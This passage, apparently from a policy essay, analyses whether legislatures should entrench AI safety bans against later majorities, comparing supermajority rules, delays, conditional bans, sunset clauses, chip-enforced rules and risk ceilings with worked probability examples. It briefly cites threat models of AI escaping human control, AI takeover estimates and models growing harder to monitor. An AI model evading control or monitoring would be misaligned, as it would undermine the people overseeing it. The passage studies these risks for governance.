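2. A political community consists of many people, who disagree in good faith about important questions and go on disagreeing for years.
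3. When a later majority rejects an earlier decision, all that need have happened is that more people have come round to the other view. Nobody has to have lost their mind.
4. There is then no reason to treat the earlier majority's view as what the community really wants and the later majority's view as a lapse.
5. A majority that entrenches its view therefore binds its opponents, who may have thought about the question just as carefully.

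Waldron accepts that communities sometimes panic, but points out that a compulsory delay would deal with a short panic and leave majority rule intact.

Almeida Ribeiro (2022), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, illustrates the objection with a scholar named Carl, who can't decide whether future generations have rights. With a deadline approaching, Carl tells his publisher which side his book will take so that he will stop thinking about the question, because the more he thinks, the less sure he becomes. Almeida Ribeiro, a judge on Portugal's Constitutional Court, agrees with Waldron that on many issues a people writing a constitution is at least as much like Carl as like Ulysses, who was guarding against a fit of madness. A legislature that passed an AI ban by 52 votes to 48 and then entrenched it would be in much the same position as Carl. If the ban needed a two-thirds vote to pass,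 as Rappaport and McGinnis propose, it would bind fewer present opponents, but later voters would still have had no say in it.

Elster eventually gave up much of the comparison. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that nobody in politics wants to be bound, and that the aim is always "to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. Elster adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. Rothwell thinks Elster conceded too much, because a commitment needn't be self-imposed and people are often committed by things outside their control. That may be right about the concept of commitment, but a later majority could accept it and still ask why it should keep a commitment that somebody else made for it.

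Kis has a more useful reply to Waldron, which accepts that people disagree reasonably but denies that precommitment has to guard against a lapse. Kis argues that it is enough for one procedure to be more likely than another to produce correct decisions, and that people can agree about this while disagreeing about the decisions. Kis's example is lawmaking by representatives instead of by referendum. A single vote in a large electorate almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to study a complicated issue. Representatives have the time, the staff and a realistic chance of making a difference.

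By Kis's reasoning, a two-thirds rule for repeal would be legitimate if it made correct decisions more likely. That depends on whether legislators vote on the evidence or with their party. The same reasoning counts against leaving repeal entirely to a referendum, but less against a popular vote that only confirms or rejects a repeal representatives have already passed. However, Kis defends choosing a good procedure, whereas a majority that has just passed an AI ban may choose a two-thirds rule simply because it protects the ban.

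### Telling a lapse from a judgement

*Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026), an essay on self-binding, raises the question of how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is fairly easy in the poem, because Circe has warned Ulysses about the Sirens, he gives his orders before he can hear the Sirens, and the crew can ignore him until the ship has passed the island. A political community has no such clear boundary between periods of sound and unsound judgement.

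Some repeals would look more like lapses than others. Suppose legislators still say that a certain kind of AI could escape human control, have no new evidence about it, and repeal the ban on it within a week because share prices are soaring. They are acting against their own stated judgement. If instead researchers had spent ten years learning to control such systems, voters had elected two successive majorities that favoured repeal, and legislators had openly debated the remaining danger, repeal would be a considered judgement, even if it turned out to be wrong.

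Real cases are harder to classify. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with dozens of unrelated ones, he gave little sign of having weighed the danger. But he had disagreed with the policy from the start, so he wasn't breaking a resolution of his own. The European legislators who postponed part of the AI Act had a sound practical reason as well as commercial ones.

It is also unclear who should decide whether a majority's wish to repeal a safeguard is a considered view or a lapse. The majority will call it considered, and the minority that blocks repeal will call it a lapse. A two-thirds rule doesn't separate the two, because it stops a 60% majority in either case. Waldron's compulsory delay does better, since a craze will probably fade during the wait and a considered view will probably survive it. But a steady bias, such as political short-sightedness, would be just as strong after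 the wait.

The legislators who entrench a ban may also be the ones whose judgment lapses, if they act in alarm after an AI disaster and bind their calmer successors.

### A majority that ends majority rule

A better democratic case for binding doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. It starts from the freedom opponents of entrenchment want to protect, which is each majority's freedom to decide for itself. A majority that permits an irreversible catastrophe takes this freedom away from every later majority. If everyone is dead, or a dictator with an army of machines has taken permanent control, nobody can vote to restore the safeguard. Binding one majority may therefore protect the freedom of many others. A majority that objects to being bound without its consent also has weak grounds for insisting on a step that could kill people without theirs.

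Majority rule has less authority here than usual. Almeida Ribeiro points out that a majority of people alive today might be a minority if future people could also vote.

*Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (Gosseries, 2021) compares two ways of constraining later people, by law and by physical fact. Gosseries doubts that anyone can strictly rule a generation they will never meet, because ruling requires enforcement and the dead can't enforce anything. If Armenian law today required a special commemoration in 2115, the Armenians of 2114 could abolish the duty. But they couldn't reverse a physical loss, so destroying an island keeps later people off it far more reliably than a law against landing there. Gosseries asks why a law on the colour of future ice cream should need democratic legitimacy if a decision about humankind's existence doesn't.

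The democratic case for entrenchment is weaker when repeal would only risk a catastrophe, because entrenchment is certain to reduce later people's freedom. Suppose an entrenched safeguard removes a fraction f of every later majority's choices, while a catastrophe would eliminate all of them. Entrenchment then preserves more choice overall if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about f. If the safeguard forbids one narrow kind of training run, f might be a thousandth, and a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points would be enough. If it keeps later people from using a technology that could transform medicine, work and defence, f might be a tenth, and the reduction would have to be about ten percentage points.

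Nobody can measure f, and choices differ in importance, but the calculation still shows why the democratic case favours narrow safeguards over broad ones. It also favours a two-thirds rule over an unamendable clause if both prevent about the same number of mistaken repeals, because the two-thirds rule lets later people repeal the safeguard when enough of them agree.

### The German climate order

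Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to climate policy on 24 March 2021. Almeida Ribeiro describes the case, in which young Germans and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal, among others, challenged the Federal Climate Change Act. The Act scheduled Germany's greenhouse gas emissions until 2030, on the way to carbon neutrality in 2050. Because warming depends closely on atmospheric carbon dioxide, the judges treated emissions as a budget. If Germans could emit ten more units in total and the law let them use seven by 2030, they would have only three for the next 20 years and would have to give up a great deal of ordinary life to stay within the limit.

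The judges decided that the Act shifted too much of this burden onto later years. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, so generous allowances now would mean severe restrictions on freedom after 2030. The judges described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom" and required legislators to take precautions to protect people's freedom during the later transition. The case rested on the young complainants' own rights, since the judges held that unborn people have no individual rights under the German constitution. The judges did recognise a general duty to protect future generations, particularly against irreversible processes.

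The order constrained the lawmakers of the time but did not lock in a particular policy. The judges rejected the complaint that Germany's climate plan was too weak overall. They held that the constitution's environmental clause leaves legislators "considerable leeway" and that courts should not, in principle, translate it into particular emission targets. A later parliament could therefore choose other targets and methods, as long as it didn't unfairly shift the burden onto later generations.

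Supporters of AI safeguards can use the same reasoning, since legislators who permit a dangerous step may use up later people's freedom entirely. But this reasoning supports a duty on today's legislators to preserve that freedom, not a right to decide how later people deal with AI. The evidence is also weaker for AI, because experts disagree about whether there is a serious danger of catastrophe, while the judges could rely on nearly unanimous scientific opinion about the cause of warming and a rough estimate of the remaining carbon budget.

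Entrenchment did play a part in the German case, because the judges were applying constitutional provisions that parliament can amend only by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But those provisions state general rights and duties. Almeida Ribeiro thinks such principles are easier to justify than fixed rules, because later legislators can balance them against other aims in different ways. Such principles also give judges more power, and Almeida Ribeiro concedes that judges are poorly suited to technical forecasting.

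### What later generations lose

Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, argues that the stronger the guarantees a constitution gives future people, the less freedom they have to adopt their own rules by simple majority. In *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity* (2014), Gosseries distinguishes rigidity between generations from rigidity within one. Suppose a two-thirds rule stops a 60% majority from repealing an AI ban a year after it passed. Nearly all of these voters could vote when the legislature enacted the ban, so their complaint is that a minority of their contemporaries can block them. Fifty years later, most voters will have had no say in the ban or in the voting rule that protects it.

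In the 2021 paper, Gosseries argues that an inherited rule survives because some living people still support it, not because the dead enforce it. If the young want to change a constitution and the old don't, the problem is the same as if men and women disagreed. On this account, people who entrench an AI ban give a veto to whichever living minority wants to keep it. If people need the ban for only 10 or 20 years, the objection to it is mostly the familiar one about minority vetoes and has little to do with generations.

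Iñigo González-Ricoy weighs the benefits and drawbacks of constitutional provisions for future generations in the same Intergenerational Justice Review issue. Such provisions can produce better results by forcing officials to consider people who can't vote yet, assuring those who make sacrifices that others will do the same, and showing the public that a distant danger is serious. In 1997, for example, Chile's Supreme Court struck down the government's approval of a $350 million project to log 270,000 hectares of forest in Tierra del Fuego. It relied on a constitutional right to live in an environment free from contamination, and held that the right protects future generations too.

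An entrenched provision may stop fitting the circumstances of later generations. Even if it still fits, they didn't choose it and can't easily change it. González-Ricoy notes the paradox that lawmakers who entrench a provision to help future people also restrict them.

Binding later majorities is easier to defend when the rule is adopted through a demanding process, with wide participation and long debate. Spain's parliament did roughly the opposite in 2011 when it added a limit on public debt to the constitution. It drafted the limit in August, while most people were on holiday, and adopted it with little discussion and no referendum. Even the best process leaves out people who haven't been born. González-Ricoy still thinks better results can outweigh this loss where governments would otherwise badly neglect later people's interests, but sees little hope of justifying the procedure behind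 a clause that nobody may ever amend.

### Where later people could safely differ

The democratic case for binding later majorities covers rules that keep their choices open. One example is a rule that elected officials must always be able to shut down any AI system that commands weapons. Later majorities would give up very little under this rule, and without it they might lose the ability to choose at all. A ban on systems that nobody knows how to control has a similar justification until researchers learn to control them. After that, the ban would restrict later majorities without protecting their choices.

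Many AI laws could be changed without risking an irreversible catastrophe. Legislators may have good reasons to tax automation, keep AI companions away from children or deny AI free-speech rights, as the Minnesota bill would have done. If a later majority wrongly changes such a law, some people may suffer badly, but voters can restore it. Waldron's objection applies fully to these laws, because entrenching them would let one side of a reasonable disagreement make them hard for the other to change.

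Deciding how much risk later people may take is harder. A later majority might know that a step has a 1% chance of causing extinction and still want to take it for the cures it could bring. Precaution alone gives no reason to prefer an earlier majority's more cautious attitude, but the democratic case does, because the next majority can still take the step if the cautious side wins, while extinction would leave nobody to make any further decisions.

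This gives the cautious side a claim to extra weight, but a limited one, because people who die waiting for a cure lose their choices too. The claim also depends on the next majority being able to lift the ban in practice, since a ban that nobody could ever lift would also settle the question for everyone who comes later.

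## Forms of binding that leave room for correction

If later people must still be able to lift a ban, a legislature that wants to bind them needs a device that blocks mistaken repeals but allows justified ones. In the earlier worked example, legislators working under an ordinary law had a 5% chance each electoral cycle of repealing a needed safeguard and a 50% chance of repealing a useless one. A two-thirds rule cut those chances to 1% and 10%. A better device would keep the chance of repealing a needed safeguard near 1% and the chance of repealing a useless one near 50%.

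### A high bar for one decision

Requiring a two-thirds vote to amend any part of a statute makes its filing fees as hard to change as its ban on an irreversible step, such as training a system far more capable than any before it. Legislators could instead require two thirds only to permit that step and let simple majorities change the rest of the law. A later majority could then drop a useless test, merge the licensing office with another agency or relax the rules for existing models. Messner and Polborn's voting model supports a threshold of roughly two thirds for starting an irreversible project.

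Even if the step had become safe, permitting it would be as hard as under any other two-thirds rule. The advantage is that people could easily fix mistakes in the rest of the law.

Somebody has to define the step, though. If a simple majority can change the definition, it can permit the step by excluding it from the definition. If changing it takes two thirds, the definition will probably go out of date. As a compromise, a simple majority could widen the definition but not narrow it. But a bare majority could then put almost anything under a ban that takes two thirds to undo, which Rappaport and McGinnis's symmetric rule would forbid. One solution is to have any widening by a simple majority lapse after a year unless two thirds confirm it.

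Developers can also scale up gradually to avoid a rule that applies only to large jumps. Suppose the law requires two-thirds approval for any training run more than twice as large as the largest so far. A company that makes each run 50% larger than the last never needs approval, and after six increases its runs are more than 11 times their original size.

### Making a majority wait

Waldron's remedy for a short panic was a compulsory delay, which a legislature could write into law in two ways. It could let a single vote repeal the safeguard but postpone the effect until after the next election, so that a new majority could cancel the repeal. Or it could require the new legislature to vote for repeal again. Requiring a second vote is the safer default where a mistake could be final, because the safeguard survives if the new legislature does nothing, whereas a postponed repeal would take effect.

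Norway requires two stages to amend its constitution. Someone must propose and publish the amendment, and parliament can adopt it only after the next general election, by a two-thirds majority (Tremmel 2019, *Whose constitution?*). Norwegians have still changed their constitution about 200 times since 1814, while Americans have changed theirs 18 times in about 230 years, counting the Bill of Rights as one change. Waiting for an election evidently doesn't have to prevent amendments, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wait because American amendments also need the approval of three quarters of the states.

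Requiring a second legislature to confirm a repeal protects a safeguard much better against a brief enthusiasm than against a lasting bias. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first legislature has a 5% chance of voting for a mistaken repeal. If the cause is a brief enthusiasm, and the next legislature is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake, the chance that both vote for repeal is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the cause is a lasting one, such as lobbying, the next legislature might agree 80% of the time, and the chance is 4%. A second vote should block few justified repeals, because good evidence that a safeguard is useless should also last. If the first legislature has a 50% chance of passing a justified repeal, and the next agrees 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 45%.

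The wait can do harm even when the second vote reaches the right decision. If superintelligence could prevent all deaths, as in the extreme case of Bostrom's argument, about 250 million people would die needlessly during a four-year wait for a justified repeal. The wait also gives developers time to prepare. A company with four years' notice might have its data centre ready on the day the ban ended, and could take the dangerous step before people restored a safeguard they had repealed by mistake. Legislators could reduce this problem by also forbidding the preparations until the second vote.

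### Bans that end when a condition holds

Another approach is to write the conditions for lifting a ban into the ban itself. The best-known example is a public statement organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October, and Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) gives the full text. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

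More than 50,000 people, including AI researchers, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right, had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a demand for proper safety precautions, since the people building superintelligence say themselves that it could well wipe out humanity. He denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

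A conditional ban can reduce the risk of both lifting it too early and keeping it too long. An impatient majority can't meet the conditions by waiting, and a majority with good evidence of safety can appeal to the standard that justified the ban. But the statement doesn't require anyone to lift the ban once both conditions hold, so a later legislature could still keep it by mistake. It also doesn't name anyone to certify that the conditions hold.

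Scientific consensus could mean the result of a survey, the verdict of a national academy or the vote of an expert panel. The choice matters because researchers disagree widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Whoever ran a survey would also have to decide who counts as a scientist. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build it, and some of the most worried may have left the field. A panel avoids that problem, but a majority that wants repeal could appoint members who agree with it.

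Public support is easier to measure, but a poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could each produce a different result. According to Hardin, the institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Many voters would therefore let their approval depend on the scientists', which limits what the second condition, public support, can add. Suppose scientists would approve 10% of dangerous steps and 80% of safe ones, and voters, judging independently, would approve 40% and 70%. Requiring both approvals would let through 4% of the dangerous steps and 56% of the safe ones. If voters followed the scientists, the figures would stay at 10% and 80%.

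Other proposals are clearer about who would decide. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international halt that could last for decades. Their possible conditions for ending it include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. They leave the details open. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, so those two governments would probably decide whether to end the halt, and either might be able to block the decision.

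Besides banning superintelligence, the bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. A board of AI experts would give the regulator independent scientific advice. Conditions that are easy to certify tend to be poor measures of safety. Anyone could check whether the regulator had opened and published its rules, but it might do both before anyone knew how to control the systems it was reviewing. A later Congress could also prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the regulator.

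In an ordinary statute, a condition doesn't bind anyone, because a later majority can delete it. Legislators could give it force by linking it to the voting rule. A simple majority could lift the ban once an expert panel had certified the step as safe, and otherwise repeal would take two thirds. If the panel certifies 80% of safe steps and 10% of dangerous ones, the benchmark chances of repeal become:

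- 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% per cycle if the step is safe.
- 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4% per cycle if the step is dangerous.

That is nearly as safe as a plain two-thirds rule and obstructs justified repeal far less. But the calculation assumes that a false certificate doesn't persuade anyone. If legislators trust the panel, a false certificate will sway them as much as a true one, and a majority might repeal the ban half the time. The chance of mistaken repeal rises to 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%, which is worse than under an ordinary law with no panel. The arrangement would be safer than the ordinary law only if the panel approved fewer than about 8% of dangerous steps. That is a demanding standard, given AISI's evidence that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

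### Expiry and review

Unlike a condition, which may never be met, a fixed date is certain to arrive. Tremmel distinguishes constitutions that lapse automatically after a fixed time from those that endure by default, continuing unless enough people object. The same choice arises for an AI safeguard, and it matters most when a legislature is deadlocked or busy with something else. Suppose legislators would behave as follows in each electoral cycle.

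| What legislators do | If the safeguard is needed | If the safeguard is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to keep it | 70% | 20% |
| Do nothing | 25% | 30% |
| Vote to end it | 5% | 50% |

If the safeguard continues by default, as in the benchmark, it ends in each cycle 5% of the time when people need it and 50% of the time when they don't. If a sunset clause makes it expire by default, it ends 30% and 80% of the time. Expiry removes useless rules quickly, but over ten cycles a needed safeguard would have a 97% chance of lapsing at least once, compared with 40% under an ordinary law. Madison raised a similar worry about Jefferson's plan for expiring constitutions. He feared that a government that ended on a set date unless renewed would be exposed to the accidents of an interregnum. A gap of a few weeks in an AI ban could be enough for an irreversible catastrophe if a developer was ready to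 act.

A better use of a sunset clause is to let the entrenchment expire and keep the safeguard. A legislature could require two thirds for repeal for the next five electoral cycles, or 20 years, after which the safeguard would continue as an ordinary law. On the benchmark figures, a needed safeguard would have about a 26% chance of repeal over ten cycles, compared with 10% under a permanent two-thirds rule and 40% as an ordinary law. A useless one would have only a 2% chance of still being in force, compared with 35% under the permanent rule. Twenty years is also close to Jefferson's estimate of a generation, so most voters would never live under a voting rule their parents had chosen. The danger could outlast the entrenchment, however, and supporters would then need two thirds again to renew it.

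Tremmel rejects expiring constitutions and proposes regular review instead. A reform commission would meet at fixed intervals, such as every 25 years, collect requests for change from experts and citizens, and draft amendments. Its proposals would go through the usual amendment procedure, so change would need as many votes as before. The commission would mainly make it harder for people to keep an old rule out of habit. Tremmel cites research on status quo bias, the tendency to stick with earlier choices without reconsidering them.

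A commission can't do much against a determined minority. In one of Tremmel's examples, opposition to a constitutional clause varies between 67% and 74% for a century, but repeal requires 75%, so the clause survives. A review might win over the last few voters by drawing attention to the clause. If it didn't, opponents would have to wait another 25 years for the next review.

Tremmel also cites a comparative study by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, who found that constitutions that are easier to adapt tend to last longer. If the same is true of AI safeguards, making one easier to adjust might also make people less inclined to abolish it. The finding is a correlation, however, and calm countries may be better at both amending and keeping their constitutions.

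For AI, 25 years is far too long. The hardest level of FrontierMath went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months, so a yearly review would be more realistic. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation, in which officials keep learning and regularly update the rules, as the default for emerging technologies. The reasons given are that regulators know little when a technology is new, the technology keeps changing, and regulation can itself cause harm.

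For extreme tail risks, meaning very unlikely but very large harms, the same paper separately recommends that regulators specify the worst outcomes and then use methods such as scenario planning to imagine them before they happen. Regulators can't learn from an extinction the way they can improve a rule on chatbots by watching what goes wrong. Reviewing an AI ban every year therefore makes sense only if the reviewers can get good evidence without letting anyone take the dangerous step, and if the ban stays in force when they fail to agree.

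### Rules that can only loosen

Legislators could also control the direction in which a rule may change. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss this for AI chips with a built-in processor that checks how the chips are used and can enforce rules. In their basic arrangement, a group of major states would have to approve every change to the rules unanimously. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and the chip would then lock until its owner installed the latest version.

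Because the rules in this arrangement expire by default, AI chips everywhere could stop working if the states couldn't agree on new ones, and any state could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of states, such as a majority, extend the current rules during a disagreement. They warn against making that number too small, because if a single signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

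They also consider what they call a ratchet, under which the rules could only become more permissive. One way to create it is to never force updates, since owners would then install new rules only when they benefited. A ratchet protects owners from abusive tightening, such as a later rule that made every chip report to a government. Most advocates of entrenchment fear the opposite, that a later majority will loosen the rules too much. A ratchet would not prevent that, and it would make the result worse because nobody could restore a rule loosened by mistake.

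Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a ratchet is often unsuitable, because people may want to start with permissive rules and tighten them as evidence of danger arrives. Without forced updates, nobody could make owners fix security flaws either. They think a ratchet might make sense after a major incident that convinced everyone the danger was real but left its extent unclear. Governments could then prohibit all computations above a moderate size and add exceptions as they learned which uses were safe. But better algorithms might make computations below the limit dangerous, and the ratchet would stop governments from lowering the limit.

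If safeguards could be tightened but never loosened, every excessive ban would be permanent, as it is under an unamendable clause. Someone who worries about both loosening safeguards too far and keeping excessive bans would want to allow changes in both directions, perhaps with a higher threshold for loosening.

### Entrenching the aim

A legislature can also make a safeguard's goal binding and let later majorities choose how to achieve it, as climate law partly does. Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Oren Perez, argues that governments need some way to commit their successors, because voters may refuse to make sacrifices that the next government could waste. But Perez finds weaknesses in using a constitution to do this. An amendment takes scarce political capital, and later politicians may still find a way to change it. As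 domestic law, it fits poorly with problems that cross borders. It may also be unsuitable for controlling digital risks such as those from AI.

Perez's main alternative is a climate act like those of Britain and New Zealand. Each created an independent body that advises the government and monitors its progress, and each requires parliament to review that body's reports. A later government can still weaken the arrangement by ordinary means, such as cutting the body's budget or refusing to appoint members. Verfassungsblog argues that this could have severe political consequences because the public has come to respect these bodies, but the essay does not measure them. A government whose supporters disliked climate policy might even benefit politically from weakening the arrangement.

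An AI law might forbid anyone to impose more than a stated risk of existential catastrophe. An independent committee would report every year and recommend the limits needed to keep the risk within that level. Legislators would set or change those limits by simple majority, so they could replace a bad licensing scheme without having to argue that existential catastrophe no longer mattered.

The proposal from Scher and colleagues shows why the means have to be easy to change. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². But they report that better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could use a permitted run to build a system that would take 243 times as many operations today. An entrenched limit of 10²⁴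 would therefore allow more capable systems each year. Scher and colleagues would restrict research to slow this trend and let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement took effect.

Entrenching an aim makes open repeal harder but protects less well against neglect. A hostile majority could leave the aim in place, appoint a compliant committee and accept its assurance that weak limits were enough. Citizens could ask a court to intervene, but judges would have to decide a technical question that experts dispute.

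Legislators could avoid relying on committees and courts by writing the commitment into software or hardware. Perez compares this to a mayor who builds speed bumps because a later mayor would find them harder to remove than a speed limit. Code can be even harder to override, since it runs automatically whatever a parliament or court decides. Verfassungsblog therefore recommends that any such lock-in include a way to release it, and that legislators deliberate more carefully than usual before adopting one. Chips that enforce AI rules would need both the release mechanism and the extra deliberation.

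### Fixing the risk or fixing the computing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, November 2026) uses an economic model to show that it matters a great deal whether a rule fixes the aim or the means. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI systems more capable, and researching safety. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the chance of losing control of each later system. The regulator has to choose a rule before anyone knows how productive that research will be.

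A ceiling on catastrophe risk keeps the permitted risk constant and lets the delay vary, so the company has to wait longer if safety research is less productive than expected. In Gan's main scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

Fixed shares of computing have the opposite effect. Suppose the law lets the company use up to 7.7% of its computing to make models more capable and requires 25% for safety. New models then arrive on the same dates however much the safety research achieves, and the final one arrives a year late. If the research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company operates dangerous models for longer with no added protection.

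The scenario covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes the 75% figure, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%.

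In one policy that Gan studies, the company spends a year using all its computing for safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then it has more chips, so it can keep to that schedule with one eighth of its computing instead of half, and it uses the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and receive nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator can be sure that research is as productive as assumed, the smallest loss to customers under a policy of this kind is 4.1%, also with a risk of about 8%.

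The 8% depends on the assumed 75% and on many other guesses, so it isn't a forecast. The scenario is more useful for showing legislators that they may be unable to guarantee both a limit on risk and a limit on delay. Without any safety research, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times riskier than the ceiling allows. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings of the risk, each taking at least 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months with all computing devoted to safety. If development may take no more than 30 months, no policy can meet both limits once research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed. A legislature that entrenched both limits might therefore have ordered something impossible, and its successors would need the power to relax one of them.

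Legislators would also have to draft the ceiling carefully. Gan's ceiling allows three companies a combined risk of just under 5% a month. If they stayed at that limit for 30 months, the total risk would be about 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The simulated policies do much better because the risk stays below the ceiling most of the time, but the ceiling doesn't guarantee this. Gan notes that a limit on the total risk over the whole period would restrict that total directly.

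A risk ceiling isn't always the safer rule, either. Gan tested ten versions of how safety research might work, adjusting each rule to cause a year's delay. Fixed shares lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. The ceiling binds only once models are already fairly dangerous, when a delay can come too late to help. This is a reason to pair an entrenched limit on risk with ordinary laws that require early safety research.

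The model also assumes that outside assessors can measure the risk, so a risk ceiling depends on a trustworthy certifier as much as a conditional ban does. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can estimate the chance of catastrophe, but fixed shares are also hard to verify because it is hard to tell whether a company is using its chips for safety research or to make its models more capable.

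### The designs compared

The table compares each design with an ordinary statute that continues until a simple majority repeals it.

| Design | Mistaken repeal | Mistaken retention | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds only to permit the irreversible step | Less likely for that step | More likely for that step, unchanged for the rest of the law | Legislators redefine the step, or developers reach it gradually |
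| Votes by two successive legislatures | Much less likely in a brief craze, slightly less likely under a lasting bias | Slightly more likely, and every justified repeal has to wait | Developers use the wait to prepare |
| Ban until a panel certifies safety, with two thirds needed to override it | Less likely if the panel is reliable | Slightly more likely | The panel wrongly certifies a dangerous step, or never certifies a safe one |
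| Sunset clause on the safeguard | Much more likely | Less likely | Deadlock ends a needed safeguard |
| Sunset clause on the entrenchment only | Less likely until the date | More likely until the date | The danger outlasts the protection |
| Regular review, with continuation by default | Little change | Less likely | Reviewers lack good evidence, or legislators ignore them |
| Rules that can only loosen | As likely, but nobody can reverse it | Little change, since loosening stays possible | People discover a new danger and can't tighten the rules |
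| Entrenched aim with ordinary means | Less likely in the open, but neglect is still possible | Unlikely for the means, more likely for the aim | A hostile majority cuts budgets or appoints compliant officials |
| Entrenched ceiling on risk | Less likely if assessors can measure the risk | Delay grows if safety research is weak | The ceiling is too loose, or takes effect too late |
| Entrenched shares of computing | Less likely, but the level of risk is uncertain | More likely, because the shares can't adjust to new evidence | Companies relabel other work as safety research |
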